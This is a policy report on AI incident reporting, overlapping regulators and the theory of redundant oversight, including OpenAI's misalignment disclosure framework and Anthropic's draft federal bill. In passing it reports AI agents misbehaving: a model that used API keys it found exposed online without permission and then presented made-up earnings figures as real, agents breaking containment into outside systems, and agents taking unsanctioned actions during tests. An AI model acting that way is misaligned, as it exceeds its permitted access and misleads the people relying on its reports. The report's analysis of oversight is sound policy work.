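Finally, firms tell an adviser things that they would not tell an enforcer. The order's text gives developers no legal protection comparable to that for reports to CISA. A developer that gives the NSA 30 days with its model has to consider that a worrying result could lead to export controls, as Anthropic's experience suggests. It may still take part, because refusing could look worse, but it can choose how much to volunteer. A tester can discover a good deal without the developer's help, but is much less likely to discover a problem that the developer's own staff noticed in training and did not mention. Agreements between agencies can limit who sees which information, but they will reassure developers only if developers can read the agreements.

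### Who assessed the cryptographic findings

In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, email and state secrets. Two sets of findings became public within a week, and different groups of experts judged them.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, which included a new attack. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the lattice methods in current US standards, though they expected the attack to improve. NIST, which issues those standards, also assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards. The proofs were public and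 computer-checked, so experts anywhere could judge them for themselves.

The other findings are secret. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, which issued two notices on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares the notices. In one, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

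The difference between the notices probably reflects the NSA's job. Its notice was for the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, according to *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24. Military secrets may have to stay secret for decades, and a foreign intelligence service can store encrypted messages today and read them once it has a working attack. Most people's card payments do not need protection for that long. Both notices can be right, but a hospital or bank that saw only the NSA's could easily have concluded that it was in immediate danger.

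On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. They described the weaknesses as mathematical flaws that had always existed and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. NIST's newer standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. After consulting the government on what to disclose and when, the companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

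A banking supervisor knows which payment systems would be slowest to change, but it cannot tell which are most exposed without knowing which algorithms are weak. Unless officials brief it privately, it can only tell banks to replace all their older cryptography as quickly as they can. That is sound advice anyway, so keeping the weaknesses secret is easier to defend than it would be if the remedy depended on knowing them.

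None of the reporting laws described earlier clearly required the companies to tell anyone, since there had been no break-in, no one was hurt, and the models were unreleased. The companies chose to tell the US government, and other countries depended on what it passed on. The US briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Like the American agencies, the centre saw no immediate threat. Its view is valuable as a second expert opinion from outside the United States, but it came after an American briefing. Governments without a similar relationship with the US had only the public statements.

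## How do firms respond to competing duties?

Anthropic and OpenAI could choose whom to tell about the cryptographic weaknesses. After an ordinary incident, several authorities are often entitled to the same facts, but the firm still has to decide whether the event is reportable, how quickly to report it and how much to write. It can also lobby for a single reporting rule.

### What firms told GAO's panels

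The fullest accounts of the burden come from three panels that GAO held in 2025. The two in May had twelve participants in total, and the one in September had seven more. GAO reported on them in July 2025 and March 2026 respectively. Most participants represented trade associations, such as Airlines for America and the Nuclear Energy Institute. A few came from single organisations, including the engine maker Cummins, a wastewater utility and Google, the only frontier developer on the panels.

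In May, two to four of the twelve participants ("a few" in GAO's terms) said that more than half their staff's time goes to complying with cyber rules. A few also said that senior leaders and key employees have to split their time between resolving an incident and reporting it. One said that up to seven auditors could ask the same organisation for the same information, which is duplication in the strict sense. Three or four of the seven September participants made the complaint mentioned earlier, that reporting to several agencies leaves less time for the incident itself. One asked, "Do I focus on compliance, or do I focus on securing my infrastructure?"

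The half of staff time spent on compliance covers all cyber rules, including those that don't duplicate others, and some of that work probably improves security. A few of the May participants said that before the federal rules, it had been hard to get executives to invest in security at all.

GAO picked the participants at random, but only from organisations that had sent the government comments on CISA's proposed reporting rule or on harmonising cyber rules. Organisations that are content with the rules are less likely to comment. GAO also promised confidentiality, so readers cannot tell which industry gave which figure, and it did not check the figures against firms' records. America's Credit Unions, which employed one participant, later promoted the result in *GAO report on cybersecurity reg harmonization includes credit union perspective*, noting that its representative's recommendations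 included harmonising incident reporting. The panels are good evidence of how reporting gets in the way of other work, but they don't reliably measure how much time it takes.

### Strict clocks and thin reports

One September participant said firms in their industry must already report to their regulator within one hour, and that CISA's rule would add another report within 72 hours. Such a firm has little choice but to build its procedures around the one-hour deadline and treat the later report as a follow-up. The bank in the EU example would do the same with its four-hour DORA notice.

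This works for deadlines but doesn't help with content, since each authority wants different details. It also puts the paperwork in the first hours of an incident, when the firm knows least. Another participant said that collecting information for several bodies in a short time is difficult and technically burdensome.

A firm can manage competing duties by sending a brief first notice and filling in the rest later, as DORA, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act all expect. Even a brief notice is valuable if the recipient uses it to warn others, but participants in May complained that federal agencies often take so long to share information that firms have already dealt with the threat. A firm that gets nothing back has little reason to put effort into its first report.

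Nobody on the panels had evidence about how quickly firms need to report. One September participant suggested checking whether reporting within 48 hours rather than 72 brings any economic benefit. That seems worth finding out before agencies argue further about whose deadline should prevail.

### Deciding whether an event counts

Triggers such as "material", "substantial" and "reasonably believes" are legal terms, so firms tend to bring in their lawyers. The September panel included general counsel and regulatory affairs specialists. In May, a few participants said that staff spend significant time confirming definitions and working out which rules duplicate each other. At some firms, one person handles both security and legal work. Jack Nelson, quoted in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, is both chief information security officer and deputy general counsel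 at the software company Ivanti.

Asking a lawyer what the law requires is reasonable, but the firm then risks considering only whether it must report, when an engineer might have asked who needs to know. There is little public evidence on how often this happens, because firms rarely publish their decisions not to report.

Some firms respond to an unclear trigger by reporting too much. EEI (2025), a trade body for US electric companies, told a House subcommittee that one member company might file roughly 65,000 reports through 2033 under CISA's proposed rule, repeating an estimate it first gave in 2024. EEI described this as "vastly exceeding" CISA's estimate of more than 200,000 reports for the whole country, but it is about a third of that number, which is still a large share for one company.

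If the rule had started in 2026, the company would have been sending about 22 reports a day for eight years. No electric company has 22 serious incidents a day, so either the proposed definition was very broad or the company meant to report whenever it was in doubt. The figure is a forecast from an industry that wanted a narrower rule, and it does not show that firms over-report today. But firms do have an incentive to over-report, since a missed report can bring a penalty and an unnecessary one costs the firm little. The burden falls on the agency that has to read all the reports, and several of the May participants doubted that regulators have enough staff with the right skills.

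Other firms stay silent. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about its agents' takeover of the German wiki in the spring and had chosen not to disclose it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI had some basis for saying this. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' writing fits neither category cleanly. OpenAI eventually filed the EU report mentioned earlier.

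Vague wording does not explain every failure to disclose. NDTV also reports that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after outsiders had made it public. An intrusion is a security incident under almost any definition. A clearer reporting trigger would have helped with the wiki, but the RubyGems case suggests that a reporting duty also needs a way to detect unreported events.

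### Choosing a lenient authority

If two authorities can supervise the same firm, the firm may prefer the more lenient one. Whether this matters depends on how much authorities differ when they apply the same rules to the same firm. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) measured this difference for American banks in *Inconsistent Regulators*.

Many state-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them on a fixed rotation. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5. Because the rotation is fixed, a bank cannot time a federal examination for a good year, so Agarwal and colleagues could compare the ratings that the same bank received from each supervisor.

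Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly reversed this by upgrading more often. Under federal supervisors, banks reported worse loans, lower returns and more capital to absorb losses. In states where supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts, more banks failed and fewer repaid government assistance. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference in leniency to the weight supervisors gave the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

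The rotation makes the difference in ratings convincing. The evidence linking leniency to bank failures is weaker, because states differ in many other ways. The study shows how much a bank could gain if it could choose its supervisor, but it does not show banks switching supervisors.

Regulators can reach different decisions about an AI developer even when their rules share the same wording. From January 2027, California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator will apply almost the same definition of a critical safety incident, but they could still disagree about whether a particular model's deception showed "materially" greater risk. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI developers, because they receive no ratings from visiting examiners and the state AI laws apply at the same time rather than in turns, so a developer cannot escape the stricter office by waiting for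 the other one.

Developers are more likely to be able to choose their private evaluators. Several proposals would have outside firms check frontier models, and a developer that picks and pays its own evaluator has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Critics of Anthropic's draft bill have made this one of their main objections.

### What fragmentation costs

In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) studied a much wider group of companies. They used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices, into topics, and measured how widely each topic was spread across agencies. They then used companies' annual reports to identify which topics mattered to each company. A company gets a high score if the topics most important to it are spread across many agencies.

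Companies with more fragmented regulation had higher costs, lower productivity and profits, and slower growth. New firms were less likely to enter the affected industries, and small firms were more likely to leave. Kalmenovitz and colleagues attribute these effects partly to repeated requirements but more to inconsistencies between agencies.

That last finding matters because the usual remedy, a shared form, addresses repetition but not inconsistencies. The study is limited because it infers fragmentation from the text of government documents and does not count the reports that firms file. A company that moves into a more complicated business may attract more agencies and also face higher costs, and statistical controls may not fully separate the effect of fragmentation from that of the more complicated business. The study also measures what fragmentation costs companies but not any benefit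 to the public from having several agencies watch the same risk.

These findings apply only partly to AI. Frontier developers are few and rich, and because the three state laws share one definition, these developers avoid most of the inconsistency in incident reporting that Kalmenovitz and colleagues found most costly. Smaller businesses that build products on other companies' models look more like the firms in the study. A start-up selling a credit tool in several EU countries could face differing interpretations of Article 73 without a large legal department to resolve them. If fragmentation slows the AI industry, it will probably hurt such companies before it hurts frontier developers like OpenAI.

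### How AI developers report their own failures

Some AI developers have begun to publish incidents that no law requires them to report. On 16 September 2026, about two weeks after the wiki story, OpenAI published a reporting procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. "Misalignment" here means behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to collect several cases into one report.

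At OpenAI, any employee can flag a case of unexpected model behaviour. Safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the three tracks to which they assign cases.

| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
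|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex cases, which may involve notifying third parties or a broader safety review | None |

The incidents that matter most to outsiders are therefore the ones without a target date. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The delay is partly justified, since a hasty public report could expose a victim that has not yet fixed its systems. But OpenAI could tell the victim on the first day, and a target for doing so would have been more useful than a target for publishing minor cases.

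The framework does cover events that the law misses. In one of the six cases, a model asked for earnings figures searched the internet for exposed API keys (codes that let software use a paid service) and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as genuine. Nobody was hurt, so it is hard to see which AI law would have required a report. The runaway agent described earlier would also count as misalignment.

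OpenAI handles its legal duties separately, in a section of its *Frontier Governance Framework* that sets out steps for detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. One event can therefore go through two internal procedures with different definitions, one leading to a report to an authority and the other to publication on OpenAI's website. The company has to keep the two apart because its public targets would be too slow for some legal deadlines. A target of twelve business days, for example, means at least 16 calendar days, one more than California allows for an ordinary critical safety incident.

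The framework's main weakness is that OpenAI decides what to publish. The company said that its six reports were not comprehensive and did not show how often misalignment occurs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on proposed ways to report such incidents to the US government. Until these measures are in place, outsiders cannot tell whether a month with few reports means that the models behaved well or that the reviewers chose to publish less.

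Other companies are slow too. Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI, keeps a ledger of public incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. By 30 October 2026 it held 59 incidents, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew reports that the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. OpenAI took 83 days to write to Services Australia about the Medicare portal, which was slow by this standard, but not unusually so.

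The disclosures were incomplete as well as late. Only 24% fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. Without the model and version, another company using the same model cannot tell whether it has the same problem. Across the incidents, companies did not fully disclose 92% of the "core details" of an agent's setup, such as its instructions and settings.

Manifold's ledger includes only incidents that became public, so it omits any that companies have kept secret. It also omits recent incidents that will emerge later, which probably makes 70 days an underestimate. But the 70 days run from the agent's first action, while legal deadlines usually run from when a company knows or believes something has happened. Most of the Medicare delay, for example, came before OpenAI noticed anything. A company could therefore appear in the ledger with a two-month delay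 and still have reported within 72 hours of finding out. Manifold also has a commercial interest in making agents look poorly supervised.

### Lobbying for one rule

Firms also try to change the duties. Participants in GAO's panels wanted standard definitions, a single way to report, and protection against agencies using their reports to punish them. They agreed less about who should be in charge. In May, a few said progress depended on giving one federal body authority over the others. In September, one participant thought such a body could help, but three or four others feared a one-size-fits-all approach from people who did not know their industries.

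AI companies have focused on state laws. Technology groups argue that differing state rules make compliance too burdensome, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and submit to checks by independent evaluators. In exchange, it would override state and local rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. It would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

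The bill would save developers little on incident reports, because they can already send nearly the same page to all three states. Overriding Illinois's annual audit requirement would probably save them much more. As reported, the bill would also leave the federal cyber rules in place, so a listed company whose model weights were stolen would still have to consider SEC and CISA rules. State officials would depend on Commerce to pass on what it received.

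Safety advocates objected mainly to what the states would give up in return for weak federal powers. Under the bill, Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm, from a short list of causes, on the scale of California's "catastrophic risk". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this power was much weaker than the one in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that, without licensing, they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

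Though critical, Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" in comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, and noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse strong shutdown powers. Anthropic has reason to worry about such abuse, since the government forced it to withdraw two models in June. It also has an obvious interest in making such orders harder to obtain.

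Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be narrow. Cimino said common federal standards made sense for incident reporting and test disclosure, but Anthropic would clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". It also said it was looking at stricter incident reporting and ways to stop developers shopping for evaluators.

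The reply does not settle the main dispute over whether the proposed federal standard is strong enough to justify replacing state law. In June, Anthropic had said states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The critics agree with that condition but think the bill is too weak to meet it.

The bill looks better on reporting than its critics allow. Cimino wrote that it requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which appears to describe the Hugging Face break-in and perhaps the Medicare portal incident. California's law probably required no report of either. A federal rule with this trigger could close a gap in the state laws without overriding them. thezvi objected that the Hugging Face break-in would not have met the bill's threshold of $1 billion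 or 50 deaths, which is a fair point about blocking models.

Congress has so far not adopted the single rule that some developers lobbied for. By early December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. If one of them passes in its present form, those developers will have a federal regulator as well as the state ones.

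## When is it useful for two bodies to cover the same ground?

If Congress creates an AI regulator and leaves the state laws in place, several authorities will regulate the same developers. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that some overlap makes government more reliable, though firms usually call it waste.

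### Landau's case for duplication

Landau begins with an emergency landing in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to make up for a faulty rudder. Landau writes that an airliner is "a very redundant system", which is why people can rely on it.

The theory of redundancy comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes, according to *The power of aircraft hydraulic redundancy systems*, published by STLE, a society of lubrication engineers. If several parts can each do the same job, the job fails only when all of them fail together. Each extra part adds a fixed cost but multiplies the chance of total failure by a fraction, so Landau concluded that a modest amount of duplication can make a system much more reliable.

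Without backups, a process can fail often even when each step is reliable. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing, gives the example of 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time. All 100 succeed only about 37% of the time.

Administrative reformers wanted agencies to fit together without overlap. Landau objected that this design requires every agency to be perfectly reliable. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes a passage in which Landau also argues that an organisation with the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. If only one agency tests AI models and it wrongly calls a model safe, there is no other result to make anyone suspicious.

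### What a second body adds, in numbers

Suppose one body catches 80% of serious AI incidents. A second body looks at the same incidents and also catches 80%, and its misses are unrelated to the first body's. Out of 1,000 incidents, the first body catches 800 and the second catches 160 of the 200 that the first missed, so together they catch 96%.

The chance that two bodies both miss a problem equals the product of their individual miss rates only if their misses are independent. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* includes an illustration by the political scientist Jonathan Bendor that uses car brakes. If each of two brake circuits fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in 100, provided that a fault in one does not affect the other.

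Public bodies rarely miss incidents independently of each other. Suppose each of two bodies catches 800 of 1,000 incidents, but neither can see 100 of them, perhaps because both rely on developers' reports and the developers never noticed those cases. Each body then misses 100 of the 900 visible incidents, or one in nine. If those misses are independent, both bodies miss about 11 of the visible incidents (900 × 1/9 × 1/9). With the 100 hidden ones, the pair misses about 111 and catches about 89%.

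The second body now adds nine percentage points instead of 16. Creating more bodies can't raise the share of cases caught above 90% unless one of them finds a way to see the hidden cases.

Each body might also try less hard because the other exists. If one careful body catches 80% of incidents, two independent bodies that each catch a share *q* do worse when 1 − (1 − *q*)² is less than 0.8, which happens when *q* is below about 55%. If both bodies also miss the same 10% of incidents, the break-even point rises to 60%. At that rate, each catches two-thirds of the other 90%, and together they catch 0.9 × (1 − 1/9) = 80% of all incidents.

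| Arrangement | Each body catches | The pair catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 80% | 96% |
| Neither can see 10% of incidents | 80% | 89% |
| Both relax | 55% | About 80% |
| Both relax, and neither can see 10% of incidents | 60% | 80% |
| Independent misses, but both must agree before anyone acts | 80% | 64% |

In the last row, two bodies do worse than one even though neither has reduced its effort, because an incident gets a response only if both catch it (0.8 × 0.8). In the other rows, either body can act alone, which leads to more false alarms. If each body wrongly flags 5% of harmless events, the two together flag up to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. That rate seems reasonable for opening an inquiry, but it is harder to accept for blocking a model's release.

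### When agencies leave the work to each other

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, used game theory to ask when a political leader or legislature should give the same task to several agencies. In Ting's model, agencies have their own policy preferences and choose how hard to work, whereas Landau treated them rather like machine parts with fixed chances of failing.

Extra agencies help a legislature most when none of them shares its goals. If even one wants roughly what the legislature wants, extra agencies help less, and several can achieve less than one would alone. An agency that cares about a problem benefits even when another agency solves it, so it has a reason to do less itself.

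A legislature that suspects its AI regulator of favouring the industry has a good reason to add a second one. If the regulator already shares the legislature's concern for safety, a rival could weaken its effort. But even a committed regulator can make honest mistakes that a second one would catch.

Ting also found that a second agency can be unnecessary if the legislature can take the task away from the first. A government can close or replace an AI institute that it set up by executive decision, and that threat may keep the staff working hard. It cannot make the same threat to a data protection authority that EU law requires it to keep.

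How much monitors reduce their effort depends on how burdensome careful checking is. In Cheng (2005), *Redundancy and Reliability*, several monitors look for the same error and all suffer the same penalty if everyone misses it. Each weighs that penalty against the burden of looking harder. As more monitors join, each one's care makes less difference to the outcome, so each is more likely to miss the error.

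Adding a monitor helps in Cheng's model if each halving of a monitor's miss rate takes more effort than the last. Suppose a single body would choose to miss 20% of incidents. If every halving takes the same effort, two bodies that share the effort equally will each miss about 45%, and together they will catch 80%, the same as one body. If each halving takes twice as much effort as the one before, each body will catch about 66% and the pair about 88%. The second case seems more realistic, since the last few incidents are usually the hardest to find. A second body should therefore raise the catch rate, but only by about half as much as it would if each body still missed only 20%.

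The penalty for missing a problem also matters. If each body is held responsible for what it misses, even when the other finds it, neither gains by relying on the other. Two AI testing bodies could record their findings separately before comparing them, and a government could then publish what each had missed.

When two people are assigned the same check, each can rely on the other, so that nobody makes it. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes two pilots who each had to identify some helicopters independently. The second pilot could not see clearly and reported only that there were two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

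### When a backup adds a danger of its own

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less safe. He gave three reasons: one failure can disable every backup, people may shirk when others share the job, and a sense of safety may encourage them to take more risks.

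The first reason is clearest with aircraft engines. In an example from Farnam Street's extracts, 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. If an engine fails on one flight in 1,000 and a plane can fly on any engine that still works, single-engine planes crash 1,000 times in a million flights. With two engines, each fails catastrophically 400 times, so about 800 planes crash. With three, about 1,200 do, which is worse than having no backup. Boeing made a similar calculation when it chose two engines for its 777.

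Backups can also fail together from an outside cause. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals, called O-rings, in a critical rocket joint. In January 1986 unusual cold stiffened both, and the shuttle exploded. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes failures that spread from one part to another, like the engine fire, from failures with a common external cause, like the cold. Yellman thought Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

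The distinction is useful for AI bodies because the remedies differ. A spreading failure is possible only if a new body can cause harm itself. A tester that runs hacking agents can, and the British institute has already counted unsanctioned actions by agents during its own tests. An office that only reads written reports could leak them, but it has no agent that could escape. Governments should therefore be more cautious about adding testers that run dangerous experiments than about adding reviewers who study the results.

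When overlapping bodies fail together, the cause is probably a shared source of information. All the Australian offices that eventually heard about the Medicare intrusion depended on one email from OpenAI, so doubling the number of offices would not have uncovered it any sooner.

*Challenger* also illustrates Sagan's third reason. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the company that made the rocket stopped supporting a delay after an official reminded them of the second seal. Similarly, a developer might release a riskier model because two governments had tested it. This danger arises only if people relax their own standards because of the second test, so the developer could set its release conditions before it knows who will do the testing.

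*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) replies to Sagan's shirking argument with a different calculation. In the example it discusses, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. By the same multiplication as before, two guards together are 84% effective, three are slightly less effective, and six are completely ineffective. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, instead assumed that each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Total effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines gradually after that.

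Bunn argued that no public data showed which curve was right. But two guards do better than one on both curves, so the disagreement is mainly about the third guard and beyond. This is mildly encouraging for a government considering a second AI body, but much less so for one that already has several.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a security force whose managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low. Hiring could backfire when it brought in infiltrators faster than managers could control them. Shirking wasted money and made the infiltration problem worse. Excessive confidence backfired only when it combined with another failure. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions but cannot confirm them. In a talk transcribed by CISAC (2017), a security research centre at Stanford, Sagan described his exchange with Bunn as fairly theoretical and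 said that good empirical work on insider threats had been lacking.

Bunn suggested mock attacks on nuclear sites, designed by people independent of the guards. AI bodies could try something similar by having an outside team give two testers the same models with planted flaws. If each tester misses 20% of the flaws and both miss the same 4% or so, their errors look independent. If both miss the same 11%, they probably share a blind spot.

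### Second opinions and second forms

The argument for redundancy supports having two bodies assess the same model or event by different methods, but not making a firm submit the same facts twice.

The cryptographers' panel and NIST could each check the public proofs of Anthropic's lattice results, so they judged the results independently. Britain's opinion on the secret weaknesses was less independent because it drew on an American briefing. If the briefing left something out, both countries could have missed it.

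When two bodies cover the same ground, using different methods matters as much as being separate organizations. Two institutes that run the same hacking tasks will tend to miss the same flaws. If one of them inspected the developer's logs or interviewed its staff instead, their mistakes would have less in common.

When a bank sends the same account of an attack to two authorities, both copies depend on what the bank noticed and chose to report. If firms report 80% of incidents and send each report to both authorities, the two together still learn of only 80%, because neither hears about the rest. The second form takes up the bank's time and gives the public no extra protection.

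Overlap may even do harm. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied partnerships between government and private contractors in China and found that redundant bureaucracy was associated with higher compliance costs for the contractors. Norman (2004) writes in *With safety and security, more can be less* that dedicated workers get round safety measures that stop them doing their jobs, for instance by propping locked doors open. Staff who have to fill in a fourth form during an emergency are similarly tempted to decide that the event was too small to report.

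There is a limited case for sending a report to two places. OpenAI's email sat in a mailbox for a day and a half, and a copy to the Australian Cyber Security Centre might have brought a faster response. But software can send that copy automatically, so the firm doesn't have to write a second report.

If a bank and the company that made its AI model both report the same faulty decisions, the two firms see different parts of the event, though officials may regard the second report as a duplicate. A report from one firm can also reveal that the other failed to file. Reports from both firms come closer to Landau's idea of redundancy than two copies from the bank do.

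Some bodies examine the same system but ask different questions, as a banking supervisor and a data protection authority do with a credit model. Neither acts as a backup for the other, so merging their reporting forms would not remove a safeguard, but merging their judgements could leave one question unanswered.

### Independence, capture and competition

A second body's review is more useful if that body has different loyalties from the first. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, one US agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased offshore drilling sites, collected the government's revenue from them and policed their safety, so strict inspections could interfere with its leasing and revenue work. After the spill, the government divided these jobs among separate bodies.

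*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to examine splitting up agencies with competing missions. Such missions can hurt an agency's performance, but separating them can be worse if the underlying work needs coordination. Safety inspectors and leasing officials, for example, both need to know how a company plans to drill. The same trade-off applies to a body that both tests AI models and promotes the AI industry. Adding a second safety tester outside that body could provide a check on its work without splitting it up.

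The British and American AI institutes both need developers' permission to test their models, so one refusal can leave both without access. The EU AI Office does not need permission to test models on the EU market, so its tests would be a better check on the British institute's results than tests by another body that relies on permission, at least when developers stop cooperating.

A firm can still weaken one body at a time, and a second body may help it do so. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could choose among federal supervisors by changing their type of charter. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, attracted the large mortgage lender Countrywide in 2007. Congress abolished the office in 2010. Overlap protects the public from a captured agency when firms must answer to both bodies, but a firm that can choose between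 them can pick the weaker one. The earlier comparison of state and federal bank examiners suggests how much a firm could gain from that choice.

Political pressure can also affect several bodies at once. CAISI and the NSA have different skills, but both answer to the US president, so a White House that wanted to play down a model's dangers could pressure both. New York's financial regulator, or a British tester with its own access to the model, would be harder to silence, though Washington can influence that access too.

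Rivalry gives agencies a reason to look for each other's mistakes. The Cato Institute (2013), a think tank that favours a smaller US nuclear arsenal, describes how the Navy and the Air Force competed to provide nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union. Until the competition faded in the 1960s, each criticised the other's weapons, so outsiders heard about weaknesses that each service had little reason to admit in its own systems. But the rivalry also helped to produce three ways of delivering nuclear weapons, and Cato argues that the strategic reasons for keeping all three came afterwards.

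AI agencies could compete more cheaply by publishing different assessments of the same model and explaining why they disagree. That is difficult in the United States now because the NSA's benchmark is classified and CAISI has stopped publishing its research. If CAISI's staff found a flaw in the NSA's test, Congress and the public might never hear about it.

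## Can one report serve several authorities?

A second copy of the same report gives the public no extra protection, so governments have looked for ways to let a firm report once and have the authorities share the report. A government can give firms one website to file on, one form, one definition of a reportable event, one deadline, or one authority that decides what happens next. It can adopt any of these without the others.

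| What becomes common | Example | What the firm no longer has to do | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal | The EU's proposed single entry point | Find and log in to several websites | Whether, when and what to report, and who judges the firm |
| Form | An international reporting format for financial firms | Rewrite the same facts | Triggers, deadlines and decisions |
| Definition | The "critical safety incident" in three US state laws | Analyse each law separately | Deadlines, and how officials apply the wording |
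| Clock | The 72 hours that the US Department of Homeland Security proposed in 2023 | Track several deadlines | Triggers and decisions |
| Decision-maker | The lead data protection authority under the GDPR | Answer several inquiries under one law | Inquiries under other laws |

Most of the political argument has been about portals, which leave the most differences between reporting rules in place. If the bank whose app let the attackers in could have used one, its staff would still have had to decide whether the attack was "major" under DORA and, separately, whether the stolen records put customers at risk under the GDPR. The DORA notice would still have been due on Monday evening and the GDPR notice on Thursday morning. The portal would have saved the bank from typing the same facts twice, but the financial supervisor and the data protection authority could each still have penalised the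 bank.

### The arithmetic of sharing

Authorities can share reports through agreements with one another or through a central hub. If every pair has its own agreement, *n* authorities need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, while a hub needs only *n* links. Ten authorities need 45 agreements or ten links, and adding an AI regulator requires ten more agreements or one more link. The 27 federal agencies that GAO found to have cyber incident rules would need 351 agreements.

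These figures are upper limits, since a nuclear regulator and a securities regulator seldom need each other's reports. Also, if a hub fails, every authority loses its reports, whereas a failed agreement between two authorities affects only those two. A hub passes on only what firms submit, so if ten authorities ask different questions, either the hub's form has to include them all or the authorities have to agree on a common set.

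### The European single entry point

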